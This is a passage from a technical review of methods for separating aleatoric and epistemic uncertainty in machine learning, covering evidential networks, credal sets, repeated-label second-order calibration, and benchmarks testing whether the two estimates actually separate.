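The network's a and b are the same as those of a forecaster who started with a uniform prior and saw 1/λ tosses, however many tosses the dataset actually contains. If half of the tosses are heads, the network's belief is the one she would hold after one head in 2 tosses when λ is 0.5, and after 50 heads in 100 when λ is 0.01.

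When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on growing sets of images, accuracy rose but the estimated ignorance hardly changed. The noise estimate varied with λ, although the noise in the images was fixed. But Fellaji and colleagues found that the evidential estimate of ignorance fell in about nine out of ten steps to a larger dataset. Their count includes falls of any size, so many may have been tiny.

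Shen and colleagues found an error in Bengs and colleagues' proofs for losses with a penalty, which treated the entropy of a completely certain belief as zero when it is minus infinity. The simulations in Bengs and colleagues' paper also don't quite match its argument. With λ = 1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the belief about the bias fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. Across the larger settings of λ, the results depend on the number of tosses divided by λ. This would happen if the penalty applied once to the whole record, whereas the loss the paper criticises applies it once per toss. With a single penalty, the belief narrows much as a posterior does, but λ still determines how much each toss counts.

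These corrections don't resolve the main objection. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that there seems to be no loss that makes it optimal to report second-order beliefs honestly, as log-loss does for ordinary forecasts. If so, estimating a learner's ignorance would always require a prior. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) extends the criticism from classification to numerical outcomes and counts, and again finds that the methods don't represent ignorance faithfully.

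Evidential networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues explain this by showing that training makes the sum of the outputs large on familiar data, and some versions also train it to be small on examples of unfamiliar data. An established detection method does almost the same thing without a second-order distribution. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the criticism and uses an evidential loss only as a heuristic. It uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the beliefs from collapsing to a point.

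Shen and colleagues' remedy is to train many networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, which gives it a real distribution to learn from. In their tests, this method was among the best at both detecting unfamiliar images and flagging misclassified ones. Making predictions still takes little compute, but the developer has to train the many networks first.

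### Distance and density

Another approach is to measure how far a new input lies from the training data, or how densely the data cover the region around it, without using the model's predictions. This can reveal an unfamiliar input even when every member of an ensemble gives the same answer. It measures ignorance only if nearby examples are a good guide to the outcome, which depends on the relationship being learned.

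Suppose a courier has recorded many trips, half of them 2 km long and half 10 km, and mean trip time is a straight-line function of distance. The line is best known at 6 km, the average of the recorded distances. The variance of the estimated mean time there is half what it is at 2 km or 10 km. A density measure would instead make 6 km the most uncertain distance in that range, because no recorded trip is close to it. Osband and colleagues make the same objection to rewarding a system for visiting rare situations, because in a simple linear problem the reward for rarity didn't match the uncertainty about which action was best.

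Density is also hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Some evidential networks use estimated density to set their total evidence, so that inputs in sparse regions receive little. Shen and colleagues found that these networks had no clear advantage over those without density estimation, and that the density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

### Sets of distributions

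The last approach represents ignorance as a set of distributions, called a credal set, and measures how wide the set is. Suppose someone covers the 1 and the 2 on a die so that an observer can't tell them apart. If a covered face comes up in a third of a very long series of rolls, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/3. More rolls won't narrow that range. With a single posterior, the split between the two faces would depend on the prior.

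A simple way to get such a set from an ensemble is to take the range of its members' forecasts. For the five estimates from 0.1 to 0.9, the width is 0.8. But adding members can only widen the range, so the width depends on how many networks the developer trains.

In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) instead trains a single network to put weight on groups of classes as well as on individual ones. If the network gives 0.5 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.3 to "cat or dog", the probability of a cat lies between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on how the last 0.3 divides. The width of that range, 0.3, is the ignorance. Manchingal reports that this approach detects unfamiliar images better than traditional methods do. Ordinary training labels name only one class, so they don't show how much weight belongs on "cat or dog". The design of the loss must therefore partly determine the amount of ignorance,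 as it does in evidential networks.

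## What repeated observations of the same case reveal

Most datasets record one outcome per case, such as one diagnosis for each scan. The previous section's estimates of ignorance used data of this kind, and all of them depended on a prior or on a design choice that took its place. Observing the same case twice removes much of that dependence.

### One label per case

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with X-rays. Suppose that for every scan in a large group, a system predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. In one hospital, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric because every scan is ambiguous, and half of all doctors would recommend a cast for any of them. In another, it is entirely epistemic because half of the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, but the system hasn't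 learned to distinguish them.

If one doctor labels each scan, half of the labels at each hospital are positive. The forecast is calibrated at both, as it was for the jar of bent coins. If no scan appears twice and the system can't distinguish the scans, more labels don't help tell the hospitals apart, because even a million would split evenly at both.

Failing to find a feature that separates the clear scans doesn't show that none exists. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that this limits any method that gives an interval for each case's true probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the intervals must contain the true probability 95% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. If no input ever repeats, the data can't rule out that every case is clear, with a true probability of 0 or 1 that matches its label. The intervals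 must therefore also contain the label 95% of the time. For the ambiguous scans, at least 90% of the intervals must then stretch from 0 to 1, however much data the method has.

### Two labels per case

Suppose two doctors label each scan independently, writing 1 for a cast and 0 for no cast. In the first hospital, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common. In the second, only 00 and 11 occur. If the doctors agree on all of the first ten scans, the scans almost certainly come from the second hospital, since ten agreements in a row would happen only once in 1,024 times at the first.

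Pairs also show how the uncertainty divides when a group contains both kinds of scan. Let p be the share of doctors who would recommend a cast for a given scan, and m the average of p over the group. Both labels for that scan are 1 with probability p², so the frequency of 11 in the whole group is the average of p². The two parts of the variance split are then

ignorance = Var(p) = P(11) − m²

noise = E[p(1 − p)] = ½ × P(the two labels differ)

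The formulas for ignorance and noise don't contain a prior. In the first hospital, the ignorance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and the noise is 0.25. In the second, the ignorance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and the noise is 0.

Ignorance here means, more narrowly than before, the spread of the true probabilities among cases that the system treats alike. This includes any error caused by the model being too simple, which ensembles tend to miss, as the logistic regressions did for the jar with four kinds of coin. Each of those coins lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. If someone tossed each coin twice, both tosses would land heads 41% of the time, and 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25 would count as ignorance.

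The result depends on what counts as the same case. In the jar of red and blue coins, a forecaster who can't see the colours gets the same 0.16 if she tosses each coin twice. If she draws another coin from the jar for each second toss, the two results are unrelated, so all of her uncertainty counts as noise. What she repeats therefore determines whether an unseen feature counts as noise or ignorance, which earlier looked like a modeller's choice.

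The two labels also have to be independent. If the second doctor copies the first doctor's answer half the time, 37.5% of the pairs in the first hospital are 11, and the formula gives an ignorance of 0.125 even though every scan is equally ambiguous. The labels are also only opinions, so if all doctors misread some kind of fracture in the same way, their labels agree perfectly, and a system that has learned the same mistake appears to have neither noise nor ignorance.

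In the 1960s, F. M. Lord studied the same statistical problem in psychological tests, where each person has an unknown probability of answering a question correctly (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, 2019). *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a version with coins. Suppose someone tosses each of many coins twice and the four possible results are equally common. Almost all of the coins must then be close to fair, so a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair too. The tosses of the other coins therefore improve the estimate for this one.

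### Predicting pairs

A hospital can't ask two doctors about every future scan, or it would hardly need the system. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, therefore train a network on pairs, so that it can estimate its ignorance about a new case from the input alone:

1. The developer collects two independent answers for each training case.
2. The network learns to predict the first answer from the input, and the second from the input and the first answer together.
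3. For a new case, the developer takes a possible answer y and compares p(y), its probability as the first answer, with p(y | y), its probability as the second answer if the first was also y.

Johnson and colleagues call the use of the first answer cheating, by analogy with a student who peeks at someone else's exam. Peeking improves a prediction only if it reveals something about the case that the network didn't already know. The estimated ignorance, as a variance, is

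V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

In the first hospital, one doctor's opinion of a scan doesn't help predict another's, so V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. In the second, if one doctor's answer is positive, the next is certain to be positive too, so V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

A model is second-order calibrated if, among cases it treats alike, the true probabilities have the means, variances and covariances it reports. Ordinary calibration concerns only the means. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated if its forecasts of pairs of outcomes for the same case are calibrated in the ordinary sense, and that every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one such forecaster of pairs. This equivalence holds because the frequency of each pair is the average product of two true probabilities, and these averages contain the same information as the means and covariances.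 Developers therefore need no special loss, since the expected value of the usual log-loss on pairs is lowest when the forecasts are correct.

For a calibrated network, the true probability is within √(V/β) of the forecast in at least a fraction 1 − β of cases. If V is 0.0005, the forecast is within 0.1 of the truth at least 95% of the time. If V is 0.25, the bound at the same 95% level exceeds 1 and is useless. The guarantee holds across the cases with the same output, so the forecast for any particular case may be off by more than the bound.

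Pairs can also be used to check a network that isn't calibrated, even one trained on single labels. For each held-out case, the developer multiplies the errors of the forecast p̂ on the two labels:

(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)

The noise in the two labels is independent, so it averages out of the product and leaves the squared error of the forecast. In the first hospital the product is 0.25 or −0.25 equally often, which averages 0, and in the second it is always 0.25. Johnson and colleagues use these products to build intervals for the true probability without assuming anything about its form. Barber's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when no input repeats. The intervals can still be wide if the network can't tell different cases apart, and the demonstration used a million held-out pairs.

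### Tests on photographs and routes

The main test used CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, each labelled by at least 50 people. The share of people who choose a label is a good estimate of its true probability. Johnson and colleagues used half the photographs for training and tuning and the other half for testing. The competing methods received the same two labels per photograph, but as separate examples. In a harder version, the researchers scrambled the centre of each photograph and split the labels at random into more classes.

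| Method | Estimated ignorance | Actual squared error | Estimated (harder) | Actual (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its estimate of ignorance stayed the same. Average estimates can match average error when overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so Johnson and colleagues also sorted the predictions by estimated ignorance, split them into 100 groups, and compared estimate and error within each group. On the original photographs, the average gap between the two was 0.009 for the better pair network and 0.039 for the ensemble, although both classified 94.9% of the photographs correctly.

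Johnson and colleagues measure confidence in longer answers with the ratio p(y)/p(y | y), the probability of an answer y divided by its probability when y has already been given once. This separates uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. They trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, phrased in various ways. For a digit the model had learned, "That's eight" had a probability of 5.7% as a first answer and 5.5% as a second, a ratio of about 1. For a digit it hadn't learned, "Sure, that's six" rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, a ratio of 0.25. Both answers were improbable at first, but the learned one was improbable mainly because it could be phrased in many ways. The ratio should never exceed 1, yet it was in the thousands for some garbled answers, so the researchers recommend rejecting any answer whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

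They applied the same rule to a gridworld, a map made of squares, with a nine-square frozen lake between the start and the goal. In each episode one lake square was unsafe. The expert knew which one and never stepped on it, but often crossed the lake because the route through the centre earned 20 points and the route around it earned 19. A network with 85 million parameters learned from pairs of expert routes that shared the same unsafe square, but it was shown the location of that square in only half of the episodes. Ordinary imitation would lead it to cross the lake at random in the other half.

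Suppose a route crosses three lake squares, and the expert takes it equally often whenever all three are safe. Seeing the expert take the route once shows that the squares are safe, so the probability that the expert takes it first is only two thirds of the probability that the expert takes it again. One minus this ratio equals the chance that the route is unsafe, which is 1/3. In general, for a calibrated network, one minus the ratio is at least the average chance that the expert would never have taken the route.

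Johnson and colleagues accepted only routes with a ratio within 0.05 of 1. The accepted routes crossed the lake when the unsafe square was visible and went around the lake when the square was hidden. The rule also occasionally rejected a safe route. The paper shows sampled routes but gives no failure rate, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism without measuring its reliability.

### More than two labels

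Two labels per case determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities across a group, but groups with the same mean and variance can still differ. Suppose one jar holds coins that land heads 90% of the time and an equal number that land heads 10% of the time. In a second jar, 36% of the coins are fair, 32% always land heads and 32% always land tails. If each coin is tossed twice, both tosses land heads for 41% of the coins in either jar, and the other results also occur in the same proportions. The average noise measured as variance is 0.09 in both jars, but measured as entropy it is 0.325 nats in the first and 0.250 nats in the second. Three tosses per coin also give the same proportions in both jars, but with four, all the tosses agree for 65.6% of the coins in the first jar and 68.5% in the second.

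Ahdritz and colleagues therefore generalise the idea to k labels per case. Their system outputs a second-order distribution, and it is higher-order calibrated if this distribution matches the spread of true probabilities among the cases that receive it. The distribution should be concentrated on 50% in the first hospital and split equally between 0% and 100% in the second.

A higher-order calibrated system's noise estimate equals the true noise, averaged over the cases that receive the same output. This is because the estimate and the true value are averages of the same function over the same distribution. The system's ignorance estimate equals the average divergence of those cases' true distributions from their mean. Both results hold for entropy, variance and every other concave measure of uncertainty. Conversely, a system whose noise estimates are right on average under every concave measure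 must be higher-order calibrated.

The average can still be wrong for every case. If half of a group's scans are ambiguous and half are clear, the system estimates 0.347 nats of noise for each scan, when the true figure is 0.693 for the ambiguous scans and zero for the clear ones. It can't do better until it learns to distinguish the two kinds.

To calibrate an existing classifier, Ahdritz and colleagues group cases by its forecast, collect k labels for a sample from each group, and treat the observed fractions as true probabilities. If seven doctors out of ten recommend a cast, for example, the fraction is 0.7. These fractions scatter around the true probabilities with a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√k. Accordingly, if a system matches the distribution of k-label fractions to within ε, its distance from full higher-order calibration is at most

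ε + C/(2√k)

where C is the number of classes. For two classes, the second term is 0.71 with two labels per case and 0.1 with a hundred.

The labels can give better estimates than the raw fractions do. With two labels per case, a fair coin looks certain half the time because both labels match, so its average estimated entropy is 0.347 nats instead of 0.693. Tian and colleagues correct for this sampling noise and show that the error in the recovered distribution can shrink in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/√k, though their guarantee requires a number of cases that grows exponentially with k. No method can improve on the 1/k rate, because the distribution of k labels depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k.

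The number of cases needed also grows with the number of possible results. With k labels per case, ignoring order, two classes give only k + 1 possible results, while ten classes give 55 with two labels and 2,002 with five. A simpler upper bound for C classes is C^k, which is 100,000 for ten classes and five labels. To guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95% confidence, Ahdritz and colleagues' theorem requires about 8,200 cases per group with two labels each, or 278,000 with five.

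In practice, far fewer labels sufficed. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on about 36,000 photographs of faces, with ten labels each for the emotion shown and an average noise of 0.6 nats. The average error in estimated noise was 0.615 with one label per face, 0.349 with two, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. With one label, the fraction of labels for each emotion is always 0 or 1, so the method finds no noise. The 0.041 figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the "true" noise also comes from only ten labels.

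On CIFAR-10H, with 5,000 calibration photographs in up to 100 groups, the error in estimated noise fell from 0.307 with two labels per photograph to 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308, about the same as with two labels. The absolute sizes of these errors are hard to reconcile with the paper's reported average noise of 0.17, because estimating zero noise for every photograph would give an error of only 0.17. The photographs with the highest share of ignorance were mostly close crops and odd angles that people identified easily, while those with the highest share of noise were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

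### Measuring and correcting the error

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* how many pairs a developer needs to measure how far a model is from second-order calibration. With n pairs, the error of their estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can do much better. The result requires adding a little random noise to the model's outputs. Without this noise or another restriction, such as grouping the outputs, the error might never vanish, because every case could have its own output.

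The same pairs of labels can correct the model. For each output, the developer estimates how often a label is positive and how often both labels in a pair are. The first figure replaces the model's mean, and the second minus the square of the first replaces its variance. In a simulation with 20 networks trained on the same 24 examples, correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between the reported and true variance from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

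Ciosek and colleagues also tested the correction on real labels, with 20 workers labelling each of 300 texts about the weather. The task was to find texts on which two new workers would disagree. Per 100 texts checked, the corrected model found 46.4 disagreements, a correction of the mean alone found 30.9, and a ranking by the true probabilities found 49.8. The typical gain may be smaller, because the researchers constructed the model's outputs so that neither the mean nor the variance was informative on its own.

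*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one label per case. A model passes if, among cases with the same reported second-order distribution, outcomes occur as often as the mean of that distribution predicts. The test can catch a model whose 50% forecasts come true 70% of the time when the reported spread is large, but it can't show whether the spread is the right size. A model that reports an even split between 0% and 100% for every scan passes in both hospitals, even though in the first all of the uncertainty is noise and the model reports it as ignorance.

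### When a case can't repeat

Developers can sometimes repeat a case at little cost, by showing a picture to several people or by sampling many answers from a large model that they want a smaller one to imitate. A second doctor can likewise give another opinion of a patient's scan, but nobody can observe a second time whether that patient recovers. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this as a limit of the task itself, so an assumption has to replace the second observation.

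One can treat patients with the same recorded description as repeats of one case. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that intervals for the true probabilities can then shrink if the number of different descriptions is well below the square of the number of patients. With a million equally common descriptions, 1,000 patients would yield an average of about 0.5 matching pairs, while 10,000 would yield about 50. Those 50 pairs help check the forecasts overall, even though about 99% of the descriptions never occur in the data. But patients with the same record may differ in unrecorded ways, and this method counts those differences as noise.

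Another approach is to assume that the probability changes slowly as the input changes, so that near neighbours can serve as approximate repeats. Lee and Barber point out that the usual guarantees fail unless the researcher knows how slowly it changes. The method also needs a lot of data when there are many input variables. With ten variables and a known limit on how fast the probability can change, halving the width of the intervals takes about 4,000 times as many cases.

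Records of one person over time can also serve as repeated observations of the same case. Tian and colleagues give the example of a dataset that shows whether each of a million people had the flu in each of five years. Treating the yearly records as repeats assumes that each person's risk stays constant and that the years are independent. These assumptions fail if one infection gives protection the following year.

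Matching by similarity is least reliable where the system's epistemic uncertainty is highest. Suppose someone at the second hospital pairs each scan with a different one that the system cannot distinguish from it. Half of these pairs combine a clear case for a cast with a clear case against one, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common, as in the first hospital. Matched pairs can reveal only epistemic uncertainty about features that the matching takes into account.

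## Tests of whether the two estimates separate

A formula that splits total uncertainty always returns two numbers, even if both respond to the same thing. Suppose a developer reports total uncertainty twice, once as "noise" and once as "ignorance". The first number rises when the labels become noisier and the second falls when the dataset grows, so each seems to work. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* to argue that researchers must also check whether each estimate stays level when only the other kind of uncertainty changes.

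Researchers can't observe the true amounts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in an ordinary dataset. They therefore either change one deliberately and measure how both estimates change, or compare each estimate with something outside the model, such as how often annotators disagree.

### Changing the data on purpose

Kendall and Gal ran an early test of the first kind in 2017. They trained image networks on fractions of a dataset and found that the ignorance estimate fell as the data grew, while the noise estimate stayed about the same. But in 2022 Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found that the two estimates tended to move together.

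De Jong and colleagues varied the two sources of uncertainty separately. In one experiment they trained on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other they scrambled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Both changes lower accuracy, so they measured how closely each estimate followed the loss of accuracy. They used two image collections, a small table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. The correlations below are averages over these four datasets, ignoring the sign where the target correlation is 0.

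| Method | Less data: ignorance (target 1) | Less data: noise (target 0) | Noisier labels: noise (target 1) | Noisier labels: ignorance (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, entropy split | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Dropout, entropy split | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Flipout, entropy split | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble, logit split | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

(Flipout draws the weights of a network's last layers from learned distributions.)

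The entropy split's estimates mostly respond to the changes they should, but also to some they shouldn't. The logit split does worse because of how it calculates ignorance. Logits are the scores that a network converts into probabilities. To estimate ignorance, the developer draws random logits around the ensemble's average, with a spread equal to the networks' disagreement, and takes the entropy of the resulting probabilities. If every network gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, the spread is zero but the entropy is still 0.693 nats. The estimate of ignorance is therefore high even though the networks agree completely, and noisier labels raise it.

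The noise estimate also rises with more data in some experiments and falls in others. With the entropy split, it tended to rise in 13 of de Jong and colleagues' 16 combinations of method and dataset. Wimmer and colleagues had seen it fall in three of four cases. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), both estimates fell for all twelve methods when the training set grew from a tenth of CIFAR-10 to the full dataset.

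Training length probably accounts for part of this disagreement. De Jong and colleagues made more passes over the smaller datasets to keep the number of training steps equal. A network that sees a few examples many times can memorise them and become confident, and the formula then gives a low noise estimate. When they fixed the number of passes on a toy dataset, the networks trained on few examples underfitted and their noise estimates were high.

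Pretraining also affects whether the two estimates separate. When three networks started from the same pretrained weights, their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were tiny. Their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty now fell as the data grew, and its correlation with the loss of accuracy was at least 0.9.

The best result came from three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the loss of accuracy from less data and 0.015 with the loss from noisier labels. But the aleatoric estimate still tracked dataset size, with a correlation of 0.95. The test used four dataset sizes and four noise levels, once each, so a correlation near zero could come from an estimate that rises and then falls.

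A high correlation can also mislead, because it doesn't depend on how much an estimate changes. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% to 70% while the noise estimate rises from 0.600 to 0.601 to 0.602 nats, the correlation is perfect, even though the change in the noise estimate is too small to act on.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two estimates across images for each of twelve methods that output a second-order distribution. The correlation is 1 if both estimates put the images in the same order. When the estimates came from the entropy split, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. Blurring or otherwise corrupting the ImageNet photographs, which should raise epistemic uncertainty, lowered the correlations only slightly.

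The researchers also tested each estimate on the task meant for the other. The noise estimates were almost always better than the ignorance estimates at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones. The ignorance estimates did well at predicting which photographs human annotators disagreed about.

De Jong and colleagues left one class out of training and tested whether an ensemble's uncertainty estimates could identify the test examples from that class. Averaged over four datasets, the aleatoric (noise) estimate scored 0.743 and the epistemic (ignorance) estimate 0.741, where guessing scores 0.5. They had expected the aleatoric estimate to be useless for this task. One explanation they consider is that the network maps unfamiliar examples onto the same internal features as familiar ones, in which case no formula applied to its outputs could distinguish the unfamiliar examples from the familiar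 ones.

Some of the correlation follows from arithmetic. Neither part of the entropy split can be negative, so when total uncertainty is close to zero, both parts are too. A well-trained classifier is nearly certain about many photographs, so these rank at the bottom on both estimates.

In the benchmark, an ordinary network's entropy, used to estimate noise, had a correlation of only 0.15 with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score carried almost no information about human disagreement and was the best at detecting corrupted photographs. But it was the only method trained on examples of corruption at the strength used in the test, so it had learned to recognise one kind of unfamiliar image rather than to measure ignorance in general. When Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruption one step stronger,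 ensembles overtook it, and at the two strongest levels it did worse than the ordinary network.

### Two reports of a working separation

Two papers from 2026 reach more optimistic conclusions. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) takes the two estimates from different parts of a network. The network reads a text, predicts a few concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and uses these to predict the overall rating. Five small modules predict each concept, and the variance of their predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on how often annotators disagreed or couldn't tell, estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

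On restaurant reviews, the noise estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown". Without the separate output, the correlation fell to 0.356, the same as for the best competing method. The ignorance estimate hardly changed, and its correlation with prediction errors stayed at about 0.29.

Most of this gain comes from the extra labels. The new output was trained directly on human disagreement, which is what the test measures, while the competing methods had only ordinary training. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the new output without annotator labels, using a loss that learns a variance, the correlation was 0.523. On two other datasets with annotator labels, the correlation was 0.445 for toxic posts and 0.198 for emotions.

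Computing the two estimates in separate parts of the network guarantees that neither is derived from the other, but they can still rise together if the texts the modules handle poorly are also the ones people disagree about. The check on the epistemic estimate is also weak, because prediction errors also come from noise.

The noise estimate seems to measure something narrower than randomness in the rating. Among reviews with low ignorance, the system was right about 79% of the time when estimated noise was low and 86% when it was high. Accuracy should have been lower in the high-noise group if its ratings were more random. For example, annotators cannot judge the food or the service from a review that reads only "Disappointing", but its overall rating is easy to guess.

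Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced some predicted concepts with the correct ones. Accuracy rose by 18.7 points when they chose the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty and by 6.4 points when they chose those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. They take this as evidence that the two estimates pick out different concepts. But they describe correcting the top five concepts, and this dataset has only four, so both rules should have corrected all of them, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

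Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, kept the usual method, an ensemble of five networks with the entropy split, but changed the standard of success. They accepted that both estimates rise when an image is corrupted, and required only that each estimate outperform the other at its intended task. The networks classified facial expressions in photographs, each labelled by ten people.

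| Estimate | Rank correlation with annotator disagreement | Detecting corrupted photographs (guessing = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Ignorance | 0.586 | 0.599 |

Each estimate outperforms the other at its own task, but only by a small margin, and neither detects corruption well. The epistemic estimate did better on 176 pictures that didn't show a face, scoring 0.754, but scored only 0.538 on a second collection of faces. Inoshita and Ueno interpret the lower score as desirable insensitivity to a harmless change, though accuracy was 86% on the original collection and 71% on the second.

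Inoshita and Ueno then used the estimates to sort photographs. The system should reject corrupted images and keep ambiguous faces, reporting that they are ambiguous. With the threshold set to reject 70% of the corrupted images, they kept 18% of the ambiguous faces using the ignorance estimate and 9.8% using a single network's confidence. Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces, though they present their result as a 1.8-fold improvement. With the ignorance estimate, the system was still more likely to reject a clean but ambiguous face than a corrupted image, which is the confusion that separating the two kinds of uncertainty was supposed to prevent.

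De Jong and colleagues explain why the outside signals used in both studies are imperfect. Annotators may disagree because an expression is ambiguous or because some of them missed a detail that would have settled it. Corrupting a photograph can destroy information, so that even a perfect observer would be less sure. In that case, a correct noise estimate should rise along with the ignorance estimate.

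### Adding a third source

Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando conclude from such results that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can't cover out-of-distribution inputs. They tested an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% pictures of house numbers. The average epistemic estimate rose steadily with the aleatoric estimate, and it wasn't systematically higher for the house numbers than for the photographs. They also had the system leave the most uncertain images unclassified. Accuracy on the remaining images was worst when the excluded images were chosen by epistemic uncertainty, and better when they were chosen by aleatoric uncertainty or by the probability of the most likely class.

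Part of their explanation is that the mutual information in an ensemble of M equally weighted networks can't exceed ln M, however strange the input is. For five networks, that limit is 1.61 nats. It seldom constrains the estimate in practice, because five networks reach it only if each is certain of a different class. In Inoshita and Ueno's ensemble, also of five, the average mutual information for pictures without a face was 0.232 nats.

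Their other, more damaging point is that networks can only disagree about the answers they have learned to give. If all five assign a high probability to "ship" for an image of a house number, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, and adding networks that make the same mistake doesn't raise it.

The third source they propose, domain uncertainty, concerns whether the input resembles the training data at all. A second model estimates p(x), how likely the training process was to produce input x, and the system multiplies this by the classifier's probability for its answer:

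p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

A confident answer about an implausible input then gets a low score. In a test using the true value of p(x), this product beat every other score by a wide margin. No deployed system knows the true p(x), so the result shows how much a perfect density model could help, and existing models are far from perfect. Aldoma and colleagues acknowledge that these models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their training images, and that they tend to give simple images high scores regardless of content.

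They also concede that the product recombines the sources of uncertainty, so a low score could mean that the input is unusual, the outcome is random, or the classifier has too little data. The product may help a system decide when to decline, but a developer who wants to know why it declined still has to look at the parts separately.

### Correlated quantities or poor estimates

Good estimates can still be highly correlated. In ImageNet, for example, ambiguous photographs are also rarer, so a network trains on fewer of the noisiest images. De Jong and colleagues prove that if the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are correlated, good estimates of them must be correlated too.

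Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated this reply and tried to measure how much correlation was unavoidable. They replaced the noise estimate with the actual disagreement among human annotators and correlated that with each model's ignorance estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet, well below 0.78, so they attribute the rest of the correlation to the formulas.

That figure is an unreliable benchmark because it relies on the model's ignorance estimate being correct, when the question is whether that estimate partly measures noise. For nearly all the methods, the best noise estimate had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the same human disagreement, so the ignorance estimates tracked that disagreement about as well as the estimates meant to measure noise. A few annotators per photograph also give only a rough measure of noise, which weakens the correlations and creates an error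 in the other direction.

The exact calculation for coins shows how a perfect method would do on these tests. Suppose a jar holds coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster with the matching uniform prior tosses each coin twice. A third of the coins land heads once and tails once, and for each of these she estimates 0.583 nats of noise and 0.110 of ignorance. The rest land the same way twice, and for each of those she estimates 0.458 and 0.104. Both estimates are higher for the first group, so they rank the coins identically, even though she has made no approximation. A rank correlation close to 1 therefore doesn't show by itself that a method has failed.

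The deliberate changes to the data are a fairer test, and the exact calculation passes it. Averaged over the whole jar, her noise estimate stays at 0.5 nats however many tosses she makes, because the rises for some coins cancel the falls for others. Her average ignorance drops from 0.193 nats before any toss to 0.106 after two. Noisier coins don't raise her ignorance much. After a hundred tosses, it is about 0.005 nats both for a coin that landed heads 50 times and for one that landed heads 90 times.

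This last result depends on splitting uncertainty by entropy. Measured as variance, her ignorance is 0.0024 for the first coin and 0.0009 for the second, so noisier coins leave her more ignorant. With numerical outcomes too, quadrupling the noise variance quadruples the ignorance about the mean. A researcher who adds noise to a regression dataset should therefore expect a correct ignorance estimate to rise.

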